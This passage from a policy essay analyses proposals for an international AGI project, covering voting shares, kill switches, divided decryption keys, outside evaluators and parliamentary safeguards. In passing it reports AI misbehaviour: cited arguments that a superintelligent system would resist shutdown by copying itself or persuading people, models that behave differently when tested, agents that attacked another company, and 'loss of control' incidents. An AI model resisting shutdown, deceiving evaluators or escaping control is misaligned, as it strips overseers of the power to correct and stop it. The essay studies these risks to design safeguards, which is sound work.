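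Countries that stay outside the organisation but stop training frontier models would be "in good standing". They could buy limited access to the organisation's AI and trade in products made with it. They would also get some of the profits and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. Other non-members would lose all AI-related trade. The organisation would therefore control other countries' access to AI as well as operate the technology.

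These terms are meant to be temporary, with definitive ones due within five years of the development of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. Intelsat's interim terms stayed in force until new ones replaced them, but MacAskill's draft has no rule for what happens if the members miss the deadline. If they disagree about whether AGI exists yet, an expert committee decides, but he does not explain who would choose the committee. Five years is also a long time in his scenario, in which AI could improve explosively soon after AGI and the first project might grow into a world government.

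MacAskill only tentatively supports the idea. He fears that an international project would be more bureaucratic than a purely American one, and so might fall behind its competitors or make incompetent decisions that let AI escape human control. He also fears that it would concentrate power more than well-regulated private companies would, and make abuse easier. He has grown more hesitant since he first wrote the plan, partly because he now thinks it more likely that ordinary commercial incentives will make AI safe.

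### Working out the votes

Voting power would be proportional to equity. The United States would have 52 per cent, and the other eight founders would share 15 per cent. Another 10 per cent would go to countries in good standing, half of it divided equally and half by population. The organisation would sell the remaining 23 per cent in stages to other countries, companies and individuals.

Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) proposes settling ordinary matters by simple majority, which would let the United States decide them alone. It presents the core of the plan as giving other countries real influence over a few decisions while the United States runs the project from day to day. Those decisions include which company to hire, what values to train into the AI, when to deploy a model or release its weights, which countries are in good standing, and whether to amend the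 treaty. In the main text, they need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine.

How much this restrains the United States depends on which shares count:

| Shares that vote | Total votes | US share | What the US still needs for two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 100 | 52.0% | 14.7 points |
| All except the 10 points for countries in good standing | 90 | 57.8% | 8 points |
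| All except the 23 points for sale | 77 | 67.5% | Nothing |
| Only the founders' shares | 67 | 77.6% | Nothing |

If every shareholder votes, the United States needs nearly all the other founders or a good deal of outside support to pass a decision. The nine founders together have 67 per cent, just above the two-thirds they need, which leaves everyone else with just too little to block them. Even if China bought every share on sale, it could not stop a decision on which the founders agreed. Gromyko raised a similar objection to the Baruch Plan, under which the Soviet Union could have been outvoted.

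But some of the shares will carry no votes. The draft treaty gives companies a share of the profits but expressly denies them votes, and its main text gives individuals none either. If such investors bought the whole 23 per cent, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5 per cent, enough for two-thirds on its own. The same would be true before the first sale if unsold shares do not count.

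The 10 points for countries in good standing probably carry no votes either when non-members hold them, because the draft treaty gives only members influence over decisions. In that case, the United States reaches two-thirds of the vote by itself once companies hold 12 of the points on sale, since its 52 points are two-thirds of the 78 that still carry votes.

In the main text, the United States would then still need the support of five other founders. The draft treaty omits that requirement and lets major decisions pass with two-thirds of "vote share", so the United States alone could choose the company, deploy the AI, declare another country in bad standing and rewrite the treaty. This looks like an oversight, because MacAskill justifies the stricter rule as a meaningful constraint on American power.

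"Vote share" could also mean a share of all equity, including shares that cannot vote, which would almost reverse the result. The United States would always need another 14.7 percentage points, and if only the founders could vote, it would have to get them from its allies, who would hold 15. Any ally with more than a third of a point could then block a major decision. A treaty for a body this powerful would need to define the term.

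The list of major decisions also has gaps. It omits the budget, the choice of chief executive and the start of a training run. It also omits changes to the 10²⁷ limit, which the draft leaves to the organisation, so the United States could presumably extend the monopoly by a simple majority. The list includes "when to deploy a model", but using a model inside the organisation to design its successor may not count as deployment. If AI research speeds up as MacAskill thinks it might, internal use could matter more than any product launch.

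### Kill switches and divided keys

In addition to votes, MacAskill proposes giving the leaders of every founding state access to kill switches for the data centres, in case the United States tried to take them over after creating AGI. The switches protect the allies best if any one of them can act alone, but then a mistake by any one of them would stop the project. If each of nine governments had an independent 2 per cent chance of wrongly using its switch in a given year, the chance that at least one did so would be 1 − 0.98⁹, or about 17 per cent. MacAskill accepts that the United States might refuse the idea, and mentions a milder version, suggested by Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only those.

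The organisation would also encrypt the model weights so that nobody could read them without the agreement of six founders. One way to do this is a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Call the decryption key s and choose the other coefficients of this polynomial at random:

f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

Each founder receives the value of f at a different point. Any six values determine the whole polynomial, including s, but five reveal nothing about s because, in the finite arithmetic the method uses, every possible key fits them equally well. The EU's member states already hold Galileo's flight keys jointly, so governments have some experience with such arrangements.

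Divided keys protect the weights in storage, but ordinary hardware has to decrypt them to run the model, and the state hosting the hardware might then copy them. Chips that keep the weights encrypted except inside the processor would help, but they would have to withstand tampering by a government that physically held them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that Belfield's plan and other international proposals depend on hardware controls that are not yet reliable enough for the purpose. MacAskill's kill switches would need similar hardware. His draft treaty mentions neither the switches nor the divided keys.

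A kill switch might also fail against the AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that a superintelligent system with almost any goal would try to avoid being switched off, and could copy itself elsewhere or persuade people to leave it running. If this is right, the switches are useful against a government that breaks its promises or an AI that is still fairly weak, and the founders would have to use them early.

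### Six questions for each plan

The following table puts the same questions to four of the plans as to the existing bodies.

| | MAGIC | US-led partnership | AGI Corp | Intelsat for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints its leaders? | Silent | Silent, but presumably the US government | Shareholders, through the board | Silent on the chief executive; states with more than 1 per cent of the investment choose board members |
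| Who can instruct or veto? | Silent | The US government, after consulting allies | Shareholders, and the host government by law | The United States on ordinary matters; on major ones, the rules in the main text and the draft treaty differ |
| Who pays? | Member states, in unstated shares | The United States, allies and companies | Investors | Founders in proportion to equity, then other investors |
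| Who can see inside? | Cleared scientists; silent on governments | Partners, to an unstated extent | The host government, possibly through officials inside the company | Silent |
| Who can sue? | Silent | Silent, apart from "judicial oversight" | Shareholders and others, in ordinary courts | Silent |
| Who can stop it? | Its own managers, if they cannot prove that a system is safe; silent on outsiders | The US government; allies can withhold chips or money | The host government | The founders, with kill switches |

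None of the plans gives a parliament outside the United States a role in supervising the project. National parliaments would probably have to approve a treaty and would vote on their country's contribution, so they could set conditions at the start. Later they would have to work through a minister, who might know very little about an organisation as secretive as MAGIC. With Galileo, MEPs at least vote on the budget every year, and an auditor publishes reports about it.

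A company and a treaty organisation differ most clearly in whether people can sue them. People harmed by AGI Corp could sue it like any other firm. States would probably grant a treaty organisation immunity, as they did for CERN, and under the *Waite and Kennedy* judgment they would be wise to create another remedy for people with claims against it. The treaty-based plans do not propose one, such as a tribunal for dismissed staff like the International Labour Organization's, or an appeals procedure like Euratom's for companies that the organisation refuses to supply.

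People in countries outside these projects would have the least protection. MAGIC would share its benefits among members only, and Belfield leaves benefits for poorer countries to further research. Bostrom would let people everywhere buy shares. He admits that people in poor countries would have very little influence, but replies that most realistic alternatives would give them even less. MacAskill offers governments outside the project money and a promise to respect their sovereignty. But the members would decide which countries had kept the rules, and a government that lost its good standing could not appeal. Even a large country would get little from the reserved equity, since India's portion would be about 1 per cent if the whole world qualified.

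### What governments have done so far

By late 2026 no group of governments was jointly building AGI or holding the weights of a leading model. In the United States, official proposals have leaned towards a national project. Rendall and colleagues note that a commission that advises Congress on China recommended in 2024 that the government fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first.

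When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in September 2026, the United States and China set up what the White House calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in command of them. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as saying that they "should harbor no illusions" about their differences.

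Such a channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, and shared testing methods might later help inspectors check compliance with a treaty. But each country keeps its own laboratories, and Bessent described nothing that would let either country inspect, veto or stop the other's work.

The EU has come closer to joint operation because it shares computers. It set up the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking in 2018 with participating countries and industry associations. EuroHPC buys supercomputers and owns them alone or together with the institutions that host them. The most powerful is JUPITER, at Jülich in Germany. The European Court of Auditors checks EuroHPC's accounts, and the European Parliament votes on whether to approve how it carried out its budget, a procedure called discharge. EuroHPC therefore already answers to more outside bodies than most of the AGI plans provide for.

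EuroHPC decides who gets time on its machines, but researchers and companies use that time to train their own models. In February 2025 the Commission announced a €20 billion fund for several much larger "AI gigafactories" and compared the scheme to a CERN for AI. These would also be public-private facilities where companies and scientists could train their own models. Some European groups do build models together. OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of universities, companies and computing centres, began work in 2025 with a budget of €37.4 million and plans to publish its models openly. Its budget is far smaller than the hundreds of billions of dollars that Belfield thinks a leading project may soon need.

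## Whether the democratic-deficit critique is stronger against a body that holds AGI

The table below compares the ECB and the four operators on six questions. The Intelsat column describes Intelsat's permanent terms, which took effect in 1973.

| | ECB | Euratom Supply Agency | CERN | Galileo | Intelsat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints its leaders? | Heads of state and government | The Commission | The Council of member states | A board of member states and the Commission | The Board of Governors, with the Assembly's confirmation |
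| Who can instruct or veto? | Nobody on interest rates; legislators can refuse the digital euro | The Commission | The Council, but no single government | The Commission; ministers acting unanimously when security is at stake | The Board, with votes by investment |
| Who pays? | Its own income | Mostly the Commission | Member states | The EU budget | Signatories and users |
| Who can see inside? | Auditors, in part; MEPs may question the president | The Commission, auditors and an industry committee | Delegates and auditors; results are public | The Commission, member states and auditors | Signatories |
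| Who can sue? | Governments and EU institutions; private persons rarely | Companies, after an appeal to the Commission | Staff and suppliers, but not in national courts | People harmed by the operator; hardly anyone over ministers' orders | Signatories, by arbitration |
| Who can stop it? | All member states together, by changing the treaty | The Commission, one decision at a time | The Council; France and Switzerland, by cutting the power | Ministers acting unanimously; Italy or Germany could seize a control centre | Each government on its own territory |

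All four operators are under closer control than the ECB. Their sponsors can give them instructions and provide most of their money, whereas the ECB takes no instructions and funds itself from its own income.

Outsiders generally get less redress from international bodies that operate a technology than from a body like the European Central Bank (ECB). Private critics of the ECB's bond purchases sued in Germany's constitutional court, which referred the question to the EU's Court of Justice, which ruled on whether the purchases were lawful. By contrast, opponents of CERN's Large Hadron Collider never got a trial on the physics. The Euratom agency is a partial exception, because companies can appeal against its refusals.

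Five cases cannot prove that running a technology leads to close control. Governments made the ECB independent because of a theory about inflation, and they might have done so whether or not it ran payment systems. The sample also contains only bodies that states were willing to create, so it excludes the proposed Atomic Development Authority, which would have held the most dangerous technology of its day. None of the five could have used its technology to overpower its members, so they are weak evidence of how well the same controls would work against a body that could.

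AGI could strengthen the charge of a democratic deficit by adding to a body's power or weakening voters' control over it. Dahl's version would not change, since it applies to every international body. Moravcsik's and Majone's defences are more vulnerable because they depend on what the body can do and whom it affects.

### Staff, money and force

Moravcsik considered the EU of 2002 harmless partly because it had few staff, little money and no police or army. A body that held AGI could find substitutes for staff, money, police and an army.

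AGI could by definition do the work of officials, so a small staff would no longer be a sign that a body is weak. Staff at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, estimated in 2026 that its most capable unreleased model made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* If the 17 people at the Euratom Supply Agency became 12 times as productive, they would do the work of 204. The estimate comes from informal polls and interviews by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and such self-reports are unreliable. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey partly because people find it hard to judge their own productivity gains.

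The body could also sell access to its AI. If the sales covered its costs, governments would lose the influence that comes from paying, as they have with the ECB. The treaty could prevent this fairly easily by sending the revenue to the member states and making the body ask them for a new budget every year.

Force is a harder problem, because an AI that can find weaknesses in computer networks can attack them as well as defend them. A charter could forbid military work, as CERN's Convention does, but compliance would be harder to check than at CERN. A collider is of little use as a weapon, whereas an AI that designs vaccines might also be able to design a pathogen.

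Supporters of an international project can reply that member states would keep physical control, because the data centres would stand on their territory and use their electricity and chips. The plan for an "Intelsat for AGI" published by Forethought would also give governments kill switches and parts of the decryption key. No government has controls like these over the ECB. The treaty could also include the legal limits that Moravcsik admired in the EU, such as high voting thresholds.

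This is a good reply as long as the AI runs only in those data centres and governments are willing to switch it off. They could become unwilling even if the AI never escaped. A TARGET outage of a few hours disrupted payments for households and traders across the euro area. If hospitals, banks and armies came to depend on the body's AI, a government might hesitate to use its kill switch even when it had good reason to.

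### Acting without people who might refuse

EU directives depend on national officials, who can delay them or apply them half-heartedly. A body with AGI could do much more through its own systems.

Governments would still have some leverage over the services the body sold. A government could forbid its hospitals and companies to use the body's AI, just as it could have closed its Intelsat ground station. But it couldn't opt out of a cyberattack in the same way.

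People inside an organisation can refuse orders too. A general who plans a coup needs thousands of soldiers to take part, and many may refuse. AI systems that simply obeyed the body's leaders would remove this protection. Developers could instead train the AI to refuse unlawful orders, and the founding states could require a two-thirds vote to change that training. This might be a better check than soldiers' consciences, since every copy of the AI would refuse. But if the training had failed or somebody had secretly altered it, all the copies would comply, so the check's value depends on whether outsiders can test what the AI will do.

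### Deciding who gets what

Majone justified independent regulators on the condition that their decisions leave nobody worse off. A body that held AGI could hardly meet that condition. Computing time is limited, so an hour spent on one country's medical research is unavailable for another's. A company that got access a year before its competitors might drive them out of business. The body would also influence how quickly AI replaced workers, since it would decide when to release each model and at what price.

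The treaty could settle some of this in advance, as Article 60 of the Euratom treaty does for scarce uranium. Elected legislatures could approve a formula that gave each country a share of the computing time, and the staff would only have to apply it. But a formula would help much less in deciding whether to release a model this year or in five years, or what values to train into it.

A defender of the body could also point out that AGI would redistribute wealth and power whoever held it. A private company's AI would put the same translators and programmers out of work, so job losses alone are not a reason to prefer a company. But the objection to Majone's argument still holds, because the body cannot use expertise to decide how much disruption one group should accept for another's benefit.

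Moravcsik defends the EU by pointing out that it leaves the issues voters care about most to national governments. That defense would not work for a body that holds AGI either, because AGI would affect all of those issues. The body's defenders would also struggle to argue that voters find AGI boring and should therefore leave it to specialists.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Accountability restrains officials beforehand only if they expect to face the consequences. Suppose an official would gain G by breaking the charter and would lose L if punished, and that the probability of punishment is p. The threat deters the official if

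pL > G

Now suppose that the act has a probability q of putting the body beyond anybody's control, for example by giving it military superiority over its members. The condition becomes

p(1 − q)L > G

If p is one half and L is ten times G, the threat is strong when q is zero, because the expected loss is five times the gain. It fails once q rises above 0.8. A harsher punishment helps less as q approaches 1.

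Honest mistakes can be irreversible as well. If the body released a model's weights and then discovered that the model could help people make biological weapons, it could not get the copies back.

Some decisions by democratic governments are also irreversible, including the decision to go to war. Democracies usually require several people or institutions to agree to such decisions beforehand, rather than holding a referendum on each one, and a treaty could do the same for AGI. So irreversibility mainly supports vetoes before the act, and it isn't obvious that voters should exercise them directly. Delay may be irreversible too if a rival builds AGI in the meantime, although a body with a real monopoly would risk much less by waiting.

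### Could the first AGI project become a world government?

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) takes the argument about power much further. It claims that the first project to build AGI might end up governing the world without anyone having planned it:

1. Developers learn to make AI follow the principles they choose. Unless they arrange otherwise, the project's governing board has the final say over those principles.
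2. AGI speeds up AI research so much that it soon produces superintelligence, which is far more capable than any human.
3. The project gains an enormous lead over everyone else. It might automate nearly the whole economy, disarm other countries and prevent them from building superintelligence, unless they act quickly to stop it.
4. The project decides what happens next. It may give power back, but nobody can force it to.

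The note describes these abilities as speculative. Its conclusion depends on how fast AI improves, how long rapid improvement lasts and how far the project can manage without outside suppliers. If each of the first three steps had an even chance, given the steps before it, the probability of all three would be one in eight. That is too low to predict that all three will hold, but the people drafting a treaty should still take the possibility seriously.

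Some evidence suggests that AI research is getting faster. METR examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that its models' scores on a combined set of benchmarks had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and saw no significant bottleneck ahead, The Indian Express reported. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude had led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate this, and people still supervised the work.

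A doubling of the pace is far less than an explosion, and it is not evidence about whether better AI would bring military dominance. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against a superintelligent opponent. They also cite other analysts who expect espionage to make any lead short-lived. They add that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make governments quick to attack in a crisis.

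The argument applies differently depending on who holds the AGI. Forethought thinks a company is the least likely to become a world government, because its own state has police and an army and could take it over. A single government would not face that risk, but other countries could threaten war or withhold chipmaking equipment until it shared the weights. A consortium would be harder to stop because it would have more military power, could include the whole chip supply chain and would leave fewer strong rivals outside.

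Adding members would therefore make it harder for one government to control the project but easier for the project to dominate everyone else. Of the arguments here, this one counts most specifically against an international body. Forethought still prefers a consortium of democracies because, if a world government did emerge, several members could oppose one that turned authoritarian.

It defends leaving most countries out partly on the ground that the largest gain in diversity comes early. Going from one ruler to 100 million represented people multiplies the number by 100 million, while going from hundreds of millions to the whole world multiplies it by only ten or so. On a logarithmic scale, the nine founding states in MacAskill's plan, with 9 per cent of the world's people, would be about nine-tenths of the way from a dictator to full representation, compared with 9 per cent of the way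 on an ordinary scale.

The logarithmic scale makes sense if the aim is to include many moral views, since the next hundred million people probably hold views that others already hold. But if people are entitled to a say because the body has power over them, the scale makes little sense, since a Canadian's vote does not give a say to a Nigerian with similar opinions.

Forethought also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of respondents approved of government by a strong leader or by the armed forces. In the countries most likely to join the project, 31 per cent did, which is still not very reassuring. The survey is a weak reason to worry about global majority rule, because people who tell a pollster that they like strong leaders may still object to a foreign one.

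### What outsiders could find out in 2026

Most controls over an AGI project would be of little use if nobody outside it could find out what its AI did. Secrecy about the weights is a fairly small part of this problem, because they are a very long list of numbers and a member of parliament would learn nothing from reading them. Parliamentarians need to know how the AI behaves, how the project trained it and what staff use it for before release. But the security measures that protect the weights, such as closed sites and strict limits on what staff may say, can easily hide this information too.

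*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) distinguishes secrecy that disclosure can remove from opacity that may remain even after full disclosure. Some American courts use a program called COMPAS to estimate whether offenders will commit another crime. Its owner keeps the method secret, but any statistician could assess it if a court ordered the owner to hand it over. Recent AI models can sometimes detect when they are being tested and behave differently, so full access to their weights and training records may not reveal how they behave at other times.

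Working alone, Rost rated six arrangements for governing AI, and he offers his findings as hypotheses. In his sample, the arrangements for the most capable AI also tended to have the weakest institutions, so he cannot tell whether the AI's capability or the weak institutions made oversight fail. Experience with AI companies in 2026 suggests that both are real problems.

Outside researchers did gain more access to the companies than before. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. In May, METR publicly concluded that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion. An evaluator that depends on a company for access can therefore still criticise it.

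However, the companies still controlled much of what the public learned. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and disclosed at the top of its report that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account (METR, 2026). Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three researchers spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), after OpenAI's AI agents had attacked another company. It adds that the researchers had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to other AI agents.

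METR went deeper at Anthropic that autumn, interviewing staff and analysing internal data over about 11 weeks. This work produced the estimate that progress had roughly doubled. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for evaluations, although companies give it free use of their models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could publish its main conclusions, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

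Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to speed up too. He accepted that the redactions made the findings harder to check (statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). If AI progress is dangerous, it is reasonable to hide details that would accelerate it. But METR also wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders can only trust that METR chose the right one.

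The private material affected METR's conclusions. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, though not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same report called it plausible that the overall speed-up exceeded two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold. Someone with only the public version would have had less reason to suspect this.

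Both companies have also promised "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company and can follow its models as they are developed. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model comes too late, because some of the worst risks may arise while staff are already using it internally. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first four assessors on 16 November. Since those assessments have only just begun, METR's study at Anthropic is the best guide to what evaluators can learn from such access, although McCandlish says the study was not part of Anthropic's embedded programme.

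OpenAI's terms for evaluators are narrower than the "employee-level" access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised, as NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported. The blogger thezvi quotes some of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. It may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may say so. Transluce has six weeks and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although those models may matter most.

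Anthropic chose Faculty, part of the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, and will pay for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were seeking strict editorial control in negotiations with evaluators in early October. Anthropic replied that evaluators it already knew decided what to publish, but that it kept the right to approve reports by new ones.

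An international body could avoid many of these problems. Its treaty could give inspectors a legal right of entry, salaries from a separate budget and the right to choose whom to interview. A body with a monopoly would have no competitors to hide commercial secrets from, but it would still have to protect its weights and methods from spies.

No treaty can make the tests of an AI model reliable. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how humans could lose control of AI, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that results often reveal little about behaviour outside the situations tested. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure. Even an expert with full access may therefore be unable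 to tell a parliament whether a model is safe, whereas experts can usually do so for a satellite or a payment system.

### Compared with which alternative?

An international body can operate a technology without governing anyone. An AGI laboratory could follow CERN's example by doing research for its members and leaving every decision about using the results to national governments. This would be a good answer to critics if the laboratory had no other role, but MAGIC and MacAskill's plan would also forbid others to train powerful models, so they would combine the laboratory with a regulator. A laboratory that promised to do only research would also still be able to do other things.

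A pure regulator with authority over every AGI developer could also be very powerful. It could choose who built AGI by approving one company's training run and delaying another's. But its leaders would have to work through other people's laboratories, and would have no AI of their own to use against a government that tried to dismiss them. The regulator might cause as much unfairness as an operator, but seizing power would be much harder for it. This difference would shrink if it could order developers to hand over their model weights.

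Moravcsik insisted on comparing the EU with real governments. An AGI project should likewise be compared with its main alternatives, a private company and a single state.

Forethought argues that company law was never meant to control political power, and that an AI that obeyed its company's chief executive could make that person a dictator. But courts have more power over a company than over most international bodies. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over what the state's attorney general calls 80 "loss of control" incidents. If a treaty organisation had run the same AI, its immunity would probably have kept such a case out of court.

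Whether the democratic-deficit critique is stronger against an international AGI project than against one run by a single state depends on where a person lives. American voters can remove the government that runs an American project, so an international one would dilute their control a little. Dutch voters have no say over an American project, but if the Netherlands joined an international one, they would have some influence through their own government. Someone in Nigeria, if it were not a member, would have no vote over either project, and other countries might find the international one harder to restrain. The critique is therefore weaker for citizens of the smaller member states and probably stronger for people outside the member states.

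The comparison also leaves out the possibility that nobody builds AGI for now. If states could enforce a ban, it would be hard to defend an undemocratic project as the least bad option. Otherwise, the company and the single state remain the relevant alternatives.

Even the Dutch voter's influence would be limited, because governments can control the body without giving voters a say. Suppose the Dutch government joined five others in a secret vote to let the body use a new model internally. The body would have obeyed its members, but the Dutch parliament might not know about the vote, and opposition parties could not campaign against a decision they had never heard of. MacAskill's kill switches and divided keys would strengthen the Dutch government's control over the body without giving Dutch voters any more influence.

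On balance, the democratic-deficit critique is stronger against a body that holds AGI than against the EU that Moravcsik defended. The limits on staff, money and force that he saw in the EU would probably not hold for such a body, and it would almost certainly not meet Majone's condition. The critique is not clearly stronger than it would be against a company or a single state with the same AI. For people in member countries, whether it is stronger depends mostly on the treaty's safeguards.

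### Which safeguards would help

Dividing the keys among several governments protects well against one member trying to use the AI alone. If six of the nine founders must agree to decrypt the weights, any four can block it. But the weights have to be readable while the model runs, so a government that has approved decryption may be unable to withdraw its approval later. The hardware could instead require fresh approval from six founders every month and stop without it. Four founders could then stop the AI by withholding approval, without needing the courage to order a shutdown. Galileo has a similar rule, under which the High Representative's emergency orders lapse after four weeks unless ministers confirm them. None of this would restrain six governments that agreed to abuse their power together.

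To prevent irreversible mistakes, an international AGI project should have a separate accreditation board, like the one that must approve Galileo's satellites before launch. The project should need the board's approval for large training runs and the internal use of new models as well as public releases. METR could say in May that Anthropic's safety case was inadequate, but it had no power to stop anything. An accreditation board would have that power, and it could put the burden of proof on the operator by refusing approval if tests did not show whether a model was safe. Rost's companion work suggests this approach is sounder, because overseers who can no longer follow an AI's reasoning may still be able to stop it from outside.

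Such a board would face heavy pressure to approve, especially if its members represented governments that had invested billions. Galileo's board has this weakness. An AGI board should include some people whom the investing governments cannot appoint or dismiss, perhaps chosen by countries outside the project.

An expiring mandate would address a different problem, which is that nobody can know in advance what a fair arrangement will look like after AGI. Forethought recommends fixing each country's votes so that a state could not gain power by creating millions of digital citizens. It admits that fixed votes may become badly disproportionate over time, and an expiry date would force members to reconsider them. But the treaty has to specify what happens if they cannot agree. Otherwise the old terms continue, as they did at Intelsat and still do under Euratom's Chapter 6, and the member that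 benefits most from them has a strong incentive to stall.

A better rule would suspend new training runs when the mandate expired and allow only the uses that members had already approved. The largest member would lose something too, so it would have a reason to negotiate. The deadline should also come before AGI, because a body that had already gained decisive power could ignore it. MacAskill's plan allows the deadline to fall up to five years after AGI.

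Parliamentary scrutiny is the only one of these safeguards that directly gives voters more influence. Each member's parliament could have a small committee with security clearance that would see the accreditation reports and its own government's votes. In Denmark, ministers need the backing of a parliamentary committee before they negotiate important EU laws. The same rule could apply to votes on releasing weights or changing the AI's values. Ministers would object that this is slow, but such decisions should take weeks anyway, and in an emergency ministers could act first and report afterwards. The committees would need their own technical advisers, or they would just repeat what the project told them.

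A committee in The Hague would not help people outside the member countries. They need somewhere to complain, and MacAskill's plan provides nowhere. If the members declare a country in bad standing and cut off its AI-related trade, that country should be able to appeal to a tribunal on which the members' own judges are a minority. The tribunal would need the power to suspend the decision during the case, since KLE waited more than five years for the final judgment in its case against the Commission. Unlike ITSO's funding, the tribunal's should come from a fund that the project cannot withhold.

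A tribunal could correct ordinary unfairness but could not restrain a project that had become a world government. Outsiders would be safer if they already held something, such as shares of the computing power on their own territory. Members may hesitate to give potential rivals that much. But Forethought itself warns that excluded countries might steal the weights, attack the data centres or neglect safety to catch up, so members have a selfish reason to make their promises believable.
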